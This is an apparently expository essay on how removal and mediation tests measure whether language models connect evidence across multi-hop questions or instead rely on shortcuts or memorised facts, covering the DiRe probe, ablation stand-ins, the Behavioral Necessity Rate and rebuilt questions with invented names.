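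In Pearl's aspirin example, suppose 30% of patients would take aspirin without the drug. The drug raises the recovery rate by 40 percentage points if everyone takes aspirin and by 10 if nobody does, so the formula gives $0.3 \times 40 + 0.7 \times 10 = 19$ points. But those 30% may have a form of the disease that the drug can't treat when they take aspirin, in which case the 40-point average comes entirely from the other patients. If the drug's effect without aspirin is 10 points for everybody, the true direct effect is $0.3 \times 0 + 0.7 \times 10 = 7$ points. The independence condition rules out this pattern, and for it to hold here, $W$ would have to include the form of the disease.

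For observational data Pearl adds further requirements, since the people who take a drug may differ from those who don't.

These conditions matter much less for a trained network, because researchers can rerun it. With fixed weights and no random sampling, it gives the same output whenever it gets the same input. If researchers can also set the mediator, they can calculate the direct effect for each question without Pearl's averaging formula or his independence condition.

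*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* does this with a chosen component of a language model. To measure the direct effect, for example, the researchers change the gender in the text but keep the component at the value it had for the original text. They can fix that value because the component is a specific part of the network.

No one knows where $K$ is located, and neither more data nor a better causal graph would show where it is. Until someone finds the connecting step, researchers have to settle for a quantity like $I$ that doesn't require it.

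### When comprehension is the direct effect

So far, the direct effects have measured shortcuts and the indirect effect has measured reasoning. Han, Xu and colleagues (2024) reverse these roles in *Beyond Surface Structure*. They ask whether language models respond to a question's "deep structure", meaning its core content, or to its "surface structure", such as its wording and format. In their graph, comprehension is the direct effect of deep structure, and sensitivity to surface structure is the indirect effect.

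They start with questions that a model has answered correctly, such as "What is 50 times 20?" In one version they mask the 50, which changes both the meaning and the surface wording. In another they mask a nearby word that the meaning doesn't depend on, such as "is", which changes only the surface wording. They measure comprehension as the share of answers that change in the first version minus the share that change in the second. If masking the number changes 90% of answers and masking the other word changes 20%, the measure is 0.7.

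Like Guo and colleagues, they can't create the condition they need, because no question has both the original meaning and the surface of the version in which the 50 is missing. They use the version in which only the unimportant word is missing instead, and call the result an approximation. Here, at least, the substitute is an actual question that the model answers, and readers can judge how similar its surface is to that of the version without the 50.

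An appendix explains that their "direct effect" is the total direct effect, which includes the interaction. The TIE of Guo and colleagues also includes the interaction, but as part of the indirect effect. Both papers therefore count the interaction toward the ability the researchers hope to find, although one calls that effect direct and the other calls it indirect. This may well be reasonable, but it is a choice of definition that the data can't confirm.

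Han, Xu and colleagues tested 12 models from the Llama, Mistral, GPT and Claude families on five tasks, including arithmetic and common-sense questions. Their measure of comprehension was positive for most models and rose with accuracy, while a Llama model with random weights scored zero. Open models were more sensitive to the surface than proprietary ones, which depended more on deep structure, but this sensitivity fell as the open models grew larger. They also trained Llama-3 to detect toxic comments on data in which mentions of identity increasingly coincided with toxicity. On test comments that followed this pattern, accuracy stayed high while the measure fell, which is good evidence that the measure can detect at least one kind of shortcut.

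The arithmetic results are weaker evidence of comprehension, because the test shows only that the model used the number. A model that had memorized "50 times 20" along with its answer would also fail when the 50 was missing, and so would get a high score.

The same relabeling would work for multi-hop questions. If the graph showed the relation between Adler and Obama as a direct cause of the answer and the date range as a mediator, reasoning would become the direct effect without any change to the model. Even a "direct" route in a network passes through many layers, and it counts as direct only because the graph omits them.

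## What stands in for a missing paragraph

The effects defined so far all compare a real input with a reference value such as $s^*$, but the definitions don't specify that value. A network can't compute anything from a void input, as Niu and colleagues point out, so researchers shorten the text, substitute other paragraphs, corrupt the paragraph's words, or replace the output they can't observe with a learned constant. A model can seem to depend heavily on a paragraph under one of these stand-ins and hardly at all under another.

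*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways a replacement can hurt a model. The paper studies components inside a network, but the distinction also applies to paragraphs. In deletion, the model loses information that the original carried. In spoofing, the replacement adds information, so the model treats the input as a different one, or as something unlike anything in its training. Only the harm from deletion measures what the original contributed.

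In one example, a component indicates which of two inputs the model has received, and each input has its own label. Without the component, the model should give each label a probability of 0.5, for a loss of about 0.69. If researchers instead replace the component's value with its value from the other input, the model assigns probability 1 to the wrong label and the loss is infinite. The model has lost the same information in both cases, so the extra loss comes entirely from spoofing.

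### Deleting the paragraph

Trivedi and colleagues delete paragraphs for the DiRe probe. Deletion shows how a model handles a shorter text, which is a realistic situation because a search engine can easily miss a document. It also adds no new content, but it shortens the text and moves every later paragraph, and either change could affect the answer.

*The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) reports that adding irrelevant text to a question can change a model's individual predictions even when its average accuracy does not show it. Longer additions generally had a larger effect, up to a length that varied between models.

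Such flips matter for the DiRe score because it takes the lower of two grades on each question. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly on the full texts and the same 70 on the probe. Its DiRe score is 70, so none of its correct answers are attributed to connected reasoning. Now suppose the shorter texts make it lose 5 of those answers and gain 5 others, for reasons unrelated to the evidence. It still gets 70 right on the probe, but its DiRe score falls to 65, and the 5 lost answers look like connected reasoning. Deleting an irrelevant paragraph of similar length would show how many flips to expect.

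Deleting a paragraph may not remove all of its information if the model has already read it. *Context or Knowledge* (2026) studies how models report whether an answer came from a document or from memory. One of its tests dropped the document's stored internal state after the model had answered. When asked to repeat the document, Qwen3-32B reconstructed it from its own answer in 26.2% of cases. Swapping in another document was a cleaner test in that setting. The DiRe probe avoids this problem because the model reads each shortened text from the beginning.

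### Using paragraphs from other questions

In Guo and colleagues' swapped run, the remaining context comes from another question. This keeps the number of paragraphs about the same but removes all the information in the paragraphs it replaces. The run shows how the model treats $S$ alongside unrelated paragraphs, which can make a shortcut look weaker or stronger than it is.

It looks weaker if the new paragraphs happen to contain a rival answer. If one unrelated paragraph in ten gives a date range, the chance that at least one of nine does is $1 - 0.9^9$, or 61%. The Obama paragraph would then compete with a date range that wasn't in the original text.

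It looks stronger because the original distractors share words with the question and the new ones mostly don't. When the other paragraphs are about a football club and a film, the Obama paragraph is the only one about politics, so a model can select it by topic alone. That shortcut is much less useful in the original text, where several paragraphs may be about politics.

Li and Janson's experiments suggest that spoofing can have a large effect. They gave GPT-2-small, a 2019 language model, sentences in which two people go to a store and one gives something to the other, whose name the model has to supply. They then replaced the output of one component at a time. For the median component, the best constant they could find caused only 17.7% of the loss caused by a value from another random prompt. Neither replacement carried information about the original prompt, so they attribute the rest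 of the loss to spoofing. The constant caused 33.0% of the loss from using the component's average value and 11.1% of the loss from using zero. Mueller and colleagues explain that zero is a poor choice because it has no inherent meaning for a component and may be far from its usual values. A paragraph from another question is at least ordinary text, so spoofing may be a smaller problem with such a replacement.

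Using several replacements for each question would help. *The Illusion of Robustness* compared different kinds of irrelevant text and found that the questions they affected partly overlapped, with average correlations of 0.37 on one benchmark and 0.24 on another. The result for a single question may therefore depend a good deal on which text replaced the missing paragraph.

### Corrupting the paragraph's tokens

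For the corrupted run, Guo and colleagues select 15% of the tokens in $S$ and leave a tenth of those unchanged. The probability that a given token survives is

$$0.85 + 0.15 \times 0.10 = 0.865$$

If each token is changed or kept independently of the others, an answer of $k$ tokens stays intact with probability $0.865^k$. Many paragraphs mention the answer more than once, which raises the chance that the model can still read it.

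| Tokens in the answer | Survives if mentioned once | Survives at least once if mentioned twice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.5% | 98.2% |
| 2 | 74.8% | 93.7% |
| 5 | 48.4% | 73.4% |
| 10 | 23.5% | 41.4% |

So $s^*$ often still contains the fact whose absence it is supposed to represent. In the paper's example, "from 2005 to 2008" is unchanged. The text is also clearly damaged, because the rule changes about 18 of the roughly 130 tokens in an average HotpotQA paragraph, mostly to random tokens.

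Li and Janson would call this a partial ablation, because the replacement still depends on the original. It shows how well the model copes with a noisy copy of the paragraph, which is a different matter from how it copes without one. If it copes well, the corrupted run gives nearly the same score as the full run. With $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$ again as the swapped, corrupted and full scores, the sum used in training becomes

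$$z_1 + z_2 + z_3 - b \approx z_1 + 2z_3 - b$$

The second term was supposed to isolate what the model can do without $S$, but it counts the full run again, including any real reasoning in it.

The rule closely resembles one for training BERT. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, describes how BERT's training selects 15% of tokens, replaces 80% of those with a mask symbol and 10% with random tokens, and leaves 10% unchanged. The model then predicts the originals. Guo and colleagues use the same percentages but swap the shares for masks and random tokens. According to *Should You Mask 15% in Masked Language Modeling?* (2022), the original mixture was meant to reduce the mismatch between training, which uses mask symbols, and later use, which doesn't. It wasn't meant to remove information, and it gave BERT practice in restoring damaged text, though random tokens are slightly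 harder for BERT-style models to restore than masks. Three of the four models that Guo and colleagues tested are based on BERT, so they may recover some of the words that the corruption removed.

A targeted edit would be more reliable. Jiang and Bansal's decoys always change the answer, so replacing the real paragraph with a decoy, instead of adding the decoy alongside it, would remove the answer from that paragraph. Mueller and colleagues describe such comparisons as precise but narrow, because they reveal only what depends on the edited detail. For example, changing Obama's dates would test whether the model takes them from his paragraph, but not whether it selected that paragraph because of Adler.

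### A constant in place of an output

The learned constant $b$ replaces a model output rather than the text of a paragraph. When $b$ is a single number shared by all positions, it can't change which answer ranks highest. The free version has a separate value for each position, but it applies the same values to every question. These values may capture little, because HotpotQA shuffles its paragraphs and a position has no fixed meaning. Neither version estimates the shortcut for each question separately, whereas the question-only branch of Counterfactual VQA does.

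For supporting paragraphs and sentences, the free version of $b$ has two values, one for "supporting" and one for "not supporting". Only their difference matters, and it works as a threshold. Training can misplace this threshold because it subtracts it from three runs combined, while testing subtracts it from one. Suppose the swapped and corrupted texts each make the model lean toward "not supporting" by 1 point, whatever the paragraph. Training can compensate by setting the threshold to −2. At test time the model reads only the undamaged text, which doesn't cause this lean, so subtracting −2 moves every paragraph 2 points toward "supporting".

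Both papers compared a shared constant with free values:

| Score | Shared value | Free values |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual VQA, accuracy with SUM | 55.05 | 27.52 |
| Counterfactual VQA, accuracy with HM | 51.27 | 31.27 |
| Guo and colleagues, answer F1 | 73.8 | 74.0 |
| Guo and colleagues, supporting-sentence F1 | 76.6 | 82.8 |
| Guo and colleagues, DiRe score for supporting-sentence F1 | 46.3 | 54.6 |
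| Original minus DiRe score, supporting sentences | 30.3 | 28.2 |

The uncorrected image model scored 38.46%, much better than Counterfactual VQA with free values. Niu and colleagues also tried constants that followed each answer's frequency in training. These gave 38.06% with SUM, no better than the uncorrected model, and 46.29% with HM. They suggest that a shared value works best because it gives a safe estimate of the question's direct effect.

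The two sets of results probably differ because the constants correspond to answers, such as "yellow", in Counterfactual VQA and mostly to positions in the multi-hop method. In Counterfactual VQA, fitting makes the subtracted term resemble the full prediction. With free values it can do this answer by answer, so the subtraction may remove real evidence along with the bias. In the multi-hop method, freeing the values changes the answer score by only 0.2 points. The change is larger for supporting sentences, where the free values can move the threshold.

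Guo and colleagues conclude that the free version performs better. It has higher original scores and a larger difference between original and DiRe scores for answers (28.5 against 27.9) and paragraphs (27.9 against 24.7). The shared version has the larger difference for sentences, but this is little reason to prefer it, because it scores 6.2 points lower than the free version on the original texts and 8.3 points lower on the probe. Still, the choice of constant can matter as much as the choice of model, since HGN's entire gain on this measure was 3.0 points.

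Guo and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that they only approximate the missing output with learnable parameters, and say they will look for a better approach.

### A constant inside the network

Li and Janson's method, optimal ablation, may be a better approach. It replaces a component's value with a constant and lets the rest of the network run as usual. They choose the constant $a^*$ that keeps the altered model's predictions closest to the original ones:

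$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}_{\mathcal{A}}(X, a),\, \mathcal{M}(X)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{M}(X)$ is the model's ordinary output, $\mathcal{M}_{\mathcal{A}}(X,a)$ is its output when component $\mathcal{A}$ has the value $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart the two outputs are. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate computations inside networks, includes a variant that starts from the component's average value and adjusts it by gradient descent to reduce the model's loss on the task.

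The constant is the same for every question, like $b$, but the output still varies because the rest of the network processes the question and the paragraphs. If researchers knew which component connected the Adler and Obama paragraphs, they could switch it off this way and see what the shortcuts produced on each question.

The natural direct effect is defined with the mediator set to the value it would have without the paragraph. Optimal ablation instead sets the mediator to the constant that lets the model do best, so the output would not be quite the same. This gives the remaining routes as much credit as any constant can, so it gives a cautious estimate of how much the connecting step matters.

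The same idea could work for paragraphs. Researchers could train one artificial paragraph, a fixed series of vectors, to stand in for any missing one. It couldn't contain the answer to a particular question, and it should disturb the model less than a paragraph on an unrelated topic, such as football. It might still have some effect of its own, and Li and Janson concede that this may be true of even their best constants.

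### When the model has never seen such an input

A model's response to an altered text also depends on whether its training included anything similar. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue that when replacing part of the input changes a given trained model's output, the replacement is clearly the cause. They therefore think the usual objection is too weak when it says only that nobody can tell whether accuracy fell because information was missing or because the input looked strange.

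Their own objection is that the model never learned how to respond to such an input, so its response depends partly on arbitrary factors such as its random starting weights. In their example, a BERT model learns to judge the sentiment of single words. If researchers measure a word's importance by replacing it with a mask symbol, every result depends on the model's output for a lone mask symbol, which it was never trained to judge.

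Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing 20%, 50% or 80% of the words in a text, using ten training runs for each model. Accuracy was highest when they replaced the words with mask symbols or blocked the model's attention to them. Deleting the words was up to 4.72 points worse than blocking attention. Filling the gaps with plausible words from a language model, and averaging over the possibilities, was often more than 10 points worse than the best method. They treat lower accuracy as a sign that the input is less familiar, but plausible words can also mislead a model by changing what the text says. They also removed random words rather than whole paragraphs, and a text with a whole paragraph missing still reads normally. The corrupted run of Guo and colleagues is closer to what Hase and colleagues tested.

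To remedy this, they included such inputs in training by adding a copy of each example with most of its words removed and the label unchanged. Accuracy on altered texts rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between removal methods almost disappeared. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by only 0.7 points on average.

The training also changed how important the removed words appeared to be. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, Hase and colleagues used a random search to find the words whose removal lowered the model's confidence most. Removing them lowered an ordinary model's confidence by 55.8 points, but lowered that of a model with the extra training by only 31.6. Much of the ordinary model's drop may therefore reflect unfamiliarity with text that has words removed, although the training could also have taught the other model to rely less on those words.

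For multi-hop questions, this remedy could strengthen the shortcut that researchers want to measure, because keeping the label on a text that lacks a supporting paragraph rewards the model for guessing. It also produces a different model from the one they set out to study. Trivedi and colleagues limited that change by fine-tuning on only a little of the probe data. Removing only distractors during training would avoid rewarding guesses, since the answer would still follow from the text.

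A remedy that takes less compute is to correct the model's outputs without changing the model. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, found that removing parts of an input often pushes a model toward one answer. A model that detected a tumor in a brain scan switched to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant regions, even though the tumor was still visible. They fit a linear correction, $Wz + b$, to the model's scores $z$, so that its predictions on altered inputs match those on the originals. They tested this on medical images, tables and questions, using Llama-3.1-8B for the questions. The correction often did as well as retraining or better, and it worked best when they fit a separate one for each proportion of the input removed.

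The same tendency appears in much larger language models. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) removed all nouns from pairs of sentences and asked eight models whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. On one dataset, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer for 87% of the altered pairs, compared with 52% of the originals. Its raw answers kept only 22% of its above-chance accuracy, but it kept 49% after the researchers subtracted each answer's average score on the altered pairs. A general preference for one answer therefore accounted for more than a third of the apparent loss.

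A fixed set of constants can correct for this preference well because the preference is roughly the same for every altered text. But Talman and Chatzikyriakidis subtract the averages from scores on altered texts, where the preference arises, while Guo and colleagues subtract their constant from scores on intact texts at test time.

On the DiRe probe, researchers could use a correction of this kind for judgments about supporting paragraphs, which always have the same two labels. The method of Sridhar and colleagues pulls predictions on altered texts back toward the predictions on the original texts, so fitting it on texts with a supporting paragraph removed could hide the dependence that the probe is meant to reveal. Researchers could instead fit it on texts with a distractor removed, where the correct judgments stay the same, then apply it to the probe and see how much of the drop remains.

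## Whether removal tests still work when the model knows the facts

A removal test can delete a fact from the text but not from the model. This mattered less for BERT and XLNet, which stored far fewer facts about the world than current large language models do. A current model's training data probably includes most of Wikipedia, the source of HotpotQA's paragraphs. If researchers delete the Adler paragraph, the model may still use the fact that Adler worked for Obama, which it learned in training. An unchanged answer is then no longer good evidence of a shortcut.

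### Why an answer survives

Suppose a model still answers 2008 without the Adler paragraph. It may have remembered whom Adler worked for and found that person's dates in the Obama paragraph. Or it may have recalled the whole answer, or picked the only date range in the text. Here are invented probabilities that each kind of model answers 2008.

| What the model does | Both paragraphs | No Adler paragraph | No Obama paragraph | Neither |
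|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connects a remembered fact about Adler with the dates in the text | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Recalls the whole answer | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Picks the only date range | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The model that connects two facts produces exactly the same outputs as the model that picks the date range. The DiRe probe would count all three models as disconnected, because each still answers correctly and confidently on at least one of the shortened texts.

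Estimates of direct effects have the same problem if they come from incomplete texts. Guo and colleagues' swapped run keeps the Obama paragraph and replaces the others to measure that paragraph's effect alone. If the model remembers the link to Adler, the run still gives 0.9, and the estimate counts real reasoning as a direct effect. If the model recalls the whole answer, every run gives 0.9, so the paragraphs appear to have no effect, even though the model may have reasoned by connecting two remembered facts. The replacement text is meant to simulate missing information, but it can't do that when the model already knows the facts.

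Trivedi and colleagues warned in 2020 that their probe "will unfairly penalize" a model that uses facts it already knows, even if it connects them correctly. They expected their sufficiency test to reduce the problem, since a model that connects information should be better at judging whether the text is complete. That seems plausible, but a model that supplies a missing fact from memory might not notice that the text lacks it.

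Whether using memory is a fault depends on the purpose of the test. *Demystifying deep search* (2025), which evaluates systems that search for information, counts combining a newly found entity with a remembered fact as legitimate reasoning. This is sensible if the goal is a correct answer. But someone who wants to know how a model will handle confidential or very recent documents needs a test in which memory can't help.

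### Llama 2 and plausible false chains

Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024), in *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, tested Llama-2-13B, a language model from 2023, on the DiRe probe. It scored 68.7 F1 on ordinary HotpotQA questions and 44.2 on the probe, where the bridging paragraph was missing. They concluded that large language models readily exploit shortcuts, much as their predecessors did. But the 44.2 could also include answers from memory, which can't be distinguished from shortcuts by the score alone.

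They also compared Llama's answers to whole questions with its answers to the simpler questions that make them up. About a tenth of the time, it got the whole question right but at least one of the parts wrong. These cases made up over 20% of its correct answers, compared with close to 50% for earlier models fine-tuned for the task.

Their main experiment added false chains of reasoning. For a question about the seating capacity of the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs, a hockey team, played their home games, GPT-4 wrote one paragraph saying that the team played its *playoff* games at Maple Leaf Arena and another giving that arena 4,500 seats. These replaced two of the ordinary distractors. Such false chains lowered Llama-2-13B's F1 from 45.8 to 33.8 and GPT-3.5's from 77.2 to 52.7. GPT-4 lost 14 points when given four fake paragraphs.

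By contrast, the decoys of Jiang and Bansal didn't lower the score of Llama-2-13B, which was 50.3 without them and 51.7 with them. The model seems to find a connected false chain harder to reject than a paragraph that merely repeats the question's words. Its score fell by 15.2 points when the fake paragraphs belonged to the same chain and by 7.0 when they came from different chains. GPT-3.5 did slightly worse when they came from different chains.

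If a model had recalled the arena's capacity and relied on it, the extra paragraphs of a false chain shouldn't have changed its answer. The lost points therefore probably come mostly from questions where the model was using the text. We can't conclude that it was also using the text on the questions it still answered correctly.

### Measuring whether each piece of evidence is necessary

Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *REALHOP*, ran removal tests on three much newer models, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max. They started with the questions a model answered correctly from the full text. For each one, they deleted one required piece of evidence, asked the same question again, then restored that piece and deleted the next. The Behavioral Necessity Rate, or BNR, is how often a deletion made the answer wrong:

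$$\text{BNR} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{I}^+|}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{I}^+} \frac{1}{|H_i|}\sum_{h \in H_i}(1 - D_{ih})$$

$\mathcal{I}^+$ is the set of questions the model answered correctly with nothing removed, and $H_i$ is the set of evidence pieces for question $i$. $D_{ih}$ is 1 if the model still answers question $i$ correctly without piece $h$, and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose a model fails after both deletions on a two-hop question but after only one of the three deletions on a three-hop question. The questions score 1 and 1/3, so the BNR is their average, 0.67. Counting all five deletions equally would give 0.6. Averaging within each question first keeps long chains from having more influence than short ones.

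As a control, Tao and colleagues deleted a similar amount of irrelevant text. These are averages over the three models, in percent:

| Dataset | BNR | Accuracy, full text | Accuracy, irrelevant text removed | Accuracy, one piece of evidence removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 16.6 | 81.2 | 81.5 | 69.7 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 17.0 | 88.6 | 89.1 | 74.5 |
| MuSiQue | 27.4 | 87.4 | 87.3 | 65.4 |

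Removing irrelevant text made almost no difference to average accuracy, so shorter texts alone don't explain the failures. Some individual answers still changed. On MuSiQue, 2% to 3% of correct answers became wrong after one of these control deletions, so a small part of the 27.4% is probably noise.

These rates are lower than surface cues alone can easily explain. Suppose every MuSiQue question had a shortcut that needed only the last paragraph in the chain, and the models remembered nothing. Deleting that paragraph would make the answer wrong, while the other deletions would do no harm. A question with $k$ hops would then have a BNR of $1/k$. The sample has 430 two-hop, 244 three-hop and 116 four-hop questions, so the overall rate would be

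$$\frac{430/2 + 244/3 + 116/4}{790} \approx 41\%$$

The measured rate is well below that, which suggests that the models often got the answer without the paragraph that was supposed to contain it. Memory is an obvious explanation, but a different paragraph may also have contained the answer.

On HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, Tao and colleagues deleted only the marked sentences, so the evidence could also have remained elsewhere in the same paragraph. Some of these questions have only two plausible answers, so a guess will often be right. The low rates show that the models could do without much of the marked evidence, but they don't show why.

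The rate was higher on two datasets with added false chains, at 48.9% on questions with distractors from Bhuiya and colleagues and 43.5% on *FalseCoTQA*, which builds on MuSiQue. These datasets used different samples of questions, so the comparison with the ordinary datasets is only approximate.

### New names and rival answers

Tao and colleagues then rebuilt the 790 MuSiQue questions to make each step necessary. They gave the people and things in each chain invented names, so the model couldn't recall the answer. For example, Alan Reed becomes Evan Hale, whose son wrote a manuscript now on display at the Harbor Museum. The original passages stay in the text, but they are about the original people and don't contain the new answer.

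They also split some relations into two premises, neither of which is enough alone. For example, they replace a sentence placing the manuscript in the museum with one that lists the manuscript as entry E7 in an exhibition catalogue and another that gives the museum where entry E7 is on display.

Finally, they added complete paths to wrong answers. For example, Evan Hale's nephew also wrote a manuscript, which is on display at the West Museum. A model that looks for any manuscript in any museum now has two candidates, so it has to use the fact that the question asks about the son to choose between them.

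On the rebuilt questions, the average BNR rose from 27.4% to 94.4%, and the models still answered 68.5% to 83.5% of them correctly when given the full text. The increase was about the same on questions that a model answered correctly in both versions, so it didn't come from comparing different sets of questions. People checked 100 of the rebuilt questions and accepted 98.

A smaller experiment with 73 questions shows how much each change contributes. "Strict" rival paths go wrong at the step under test, while "flexible" ones may also go wrong at a later step. The numbers are again averages over the three models.

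| Version | Accuracy, full text | BNR |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.9 | 23.3 |
| New names and split relations | 93.0 | 57.9 |
| Same, with flexible rival paths | 89.8 | 85.2 |
| Same, with strict rival paths | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Same, with both kinds | 82.8 | 91.3 |

Renaming and splitting more than doubled the BNR but barely changed accuracy. This would be expected if memory had been helping the models after deletions, though the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the new names from that of the split relations. *SynthWorlds* (2025) provides clearer evidence about names. Without any text, language models scored about 20 on its multi-hop questions when the names were real and 0 when they were invented. Given the documents, the models did as well or better with invented names, so renaming doesn't necessarily make a text harder to read.

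The rival paths added roughly another 30 points, which suggests that shortcuts were still common once memory could no longer help. If each question needed either its whole chain or only its last paragraph, a BNR of 57.9% would mean that about 71% of these questions still had the one-paragraph shortcut. This estimate is rough, but it fits the large gain from adding the rival paths.

The rival paths were much harder for older models. Average accuracy for six of them, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, fell from 65.5% on the original questions to 19.5% on the fully rebuilt ones. For the three current models, it fell from 94.9% to 82.8%. On the full set of 790 questions, about two-thirds of the current models' wrong answers exactly matched the end of a rival path.

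Tao and colleagues got similar results on two other datasets. On 81 questions from FRAMES, which draws on Wikipedia articles, rebuilding raised the BNR from about 7% to 89%. They also built 216 questions with the evidence hidden in very long documents and tested 16 models on them. Average accuracy ranged from 26.1% for Kimi K2.6 to 82.6% for Claude Opus 5. The BNR was above 96% for the three models they tested with deletions, but one of these, Qwen 3.7 Max, answered only 26.9% of the questions with the full text, so its BNR is based on at most 58 questions. They didn't report a BNR for the highest-scoring models.

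### What a high rate leaves open

A high BNR shows that a model's correct answers usually depended on each piece of evidence. It doesn't show how the model combined them, a limit that Tao and colleagues acknowledge. As with the DiRe probe, the model could have just matched a shared word. On the rebuilt MuSiQue questions, each deletion removes a whole paragraph, so when both halves of a split relation are in the same paragraph, the test also doesn't show whether the model needed both.

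The rival paths make failures somewhat harder to interpret. If the test deletes the sentence about Evan Hale's son but keeps the one about his nephew, the remaining text points to the West Museum. A model that gives this answer has lost a fact it needed, but the text also offers it another answer. Without the rival path, it might have guessed the Harbor Museum correctly. Tao and colleagues don't guarantee that a rival path survives each deletion, so it is hard to know how often this happens.

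The rate also depends on how readily a model guesses. If two models read the full text in the same way, but one declines to answer when a fact is missing and the other guesses, the first will have the higher BNR. The models were instructed to give only an answer, which probably encouraged guessing.

Nor does a low BNR prove that a model failed to reason, since a redundant paragraph or shortcut can hide the reasoning here too.

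A model's written steps give some evidence about how it combines facts. In *Hop, Skip, and Overthink*, Yadav, Nalawade and colleagues (2025) had people compare the written reasoning of six models with the steps each question requires. On MuSiQue, the larger models followed the expected chain exactly in only 45% to 65% of cases, though they answered relatively many questions correctly. The gap between correct answers and exact chains was largest for DeepSeek-R1. But a model that took every required step and then consulted an irrelevant document didn't count as following the chain exactly, so many of the other cases may have included sound reasoning. Written steps may also differ from the computation that produced the answer.

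### Answering with no text at all

A simple check for memory is a closed-book test, in which the model gets the question without any paragraphs. *Hi-Q* (2026) ran this test on GPT-4o-mini and found scores far below those with retrieved documents, especially on MuSiQue. It also notes that stronger models answer more questions from memory, which makes their accuracy less informative about how well they use the documents. But a model that fails the closed-book test may still use memory when it has some of the text. For example, it may remember who Adler worked for but not the dates, so it fails without text but fills in the missing link when it has the Obama paragraph. Researchers should therefore also ask about each fact separately.

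Closed-book questions can also have shortcuts. If Adler's name and the year 2008 often appeared together in the training data, a model could associate them directly without using Obama as the link. Researchers can reduce this risk by leaving out questions whose first and last entities may have appeared together in training. Pan and colleagues report that removing such direct associations lowered performance by nearly a factor of three in one set of experiments. Developers rarely publish their training data, so this filter can only be approximate.

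Another solution is to teach a model invented facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) did this by fine-tuning models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. Without writing out steps, the models failed to combine two invented facts, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. They could not have recalled the whole answer in those cases, because one of the facts was invented, so they must have connected the newly learned fact with an older one. A model might connect a supplied paragraph with a remembered fact in a similar way.

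More recent models do better on real facts. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) tests models on questions that link facts unlikely to occur together, such as who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year found by adding 1900 to the atomic number of rubidium. Always giving the most common answer to questions of this type would be right less than 5% of the time. When answering immediately, GPT-4 got 9.7% of two-hop questions right and Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. On three-hop questions, they got 3.9% and 34%.

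Gemini's scores are for prompts that also included the numbers from 1 to 300, which seem to give the model more room to compute. Without them, it got 46% of the two-hop questions right. Gemini's reasoning mode can't be switched off, so Greenblatt counted any response that returned visible reasoning as wrong. There is a small chance some reasoning went undetected.

The limit has since risen. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* estimates that GPT-6 Astra can handle roughly four to five hops without visible reasoning, even when some of the facts are fairly rare. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol is two to three.

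Open models are still much worse at connecting facts from memory than from text. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models with reasoning switched off. It used questions such as "When was the director of *Jaws* born?" and left out chains in which Wikidata, a public database of facts, directly linked entities that weren't neighbors in the chain. Every model answered all the two-hop questions correctly when the text gave the facts under invented names. From memory alone, the models answered only 37% to 64% correctly, even though each had shown that it could recall every fact.

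The models did best when they could use both memory and the text. On six-hop questions, they got 2% to 6% right from memory, 4% to 29% from text with invented names, and 36% to 71% from text with real names. Real names may be easier to follow for other reasons, but the result suggests that models can use memory to support their reading even when they can't answer from memory alone. Most multi-hop datasets use real names, so this use of memory could affect scores on the full text as well as on texts with a paragraph missing.

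Writing out steps helps models connect facts they can recall. In *Omanic*, Gu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested models on four-hop multiple-choice questions and also asked about each step separately. Even when models answered all four steps correctly, they got only about 60% of the full questions right when answering directly. Writing out the steps raised that accuracy by 21.9 points, but it made almost no difference when models got three of the four steps wrong.

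A model that writes out its reasoning may therefore be better at supplying a deleted fact, if it already knows that fact. Researchers could test this by measuring the BNR of the same model with and without written reasoning, on both original and renamed questions. If written reasoning lowered the BNR only on the original questions, the model would probably be recalling the missing fact from memory. If it lowered the BNR on the renamed questions too, the remaining text probably still contained a clue to the answer.
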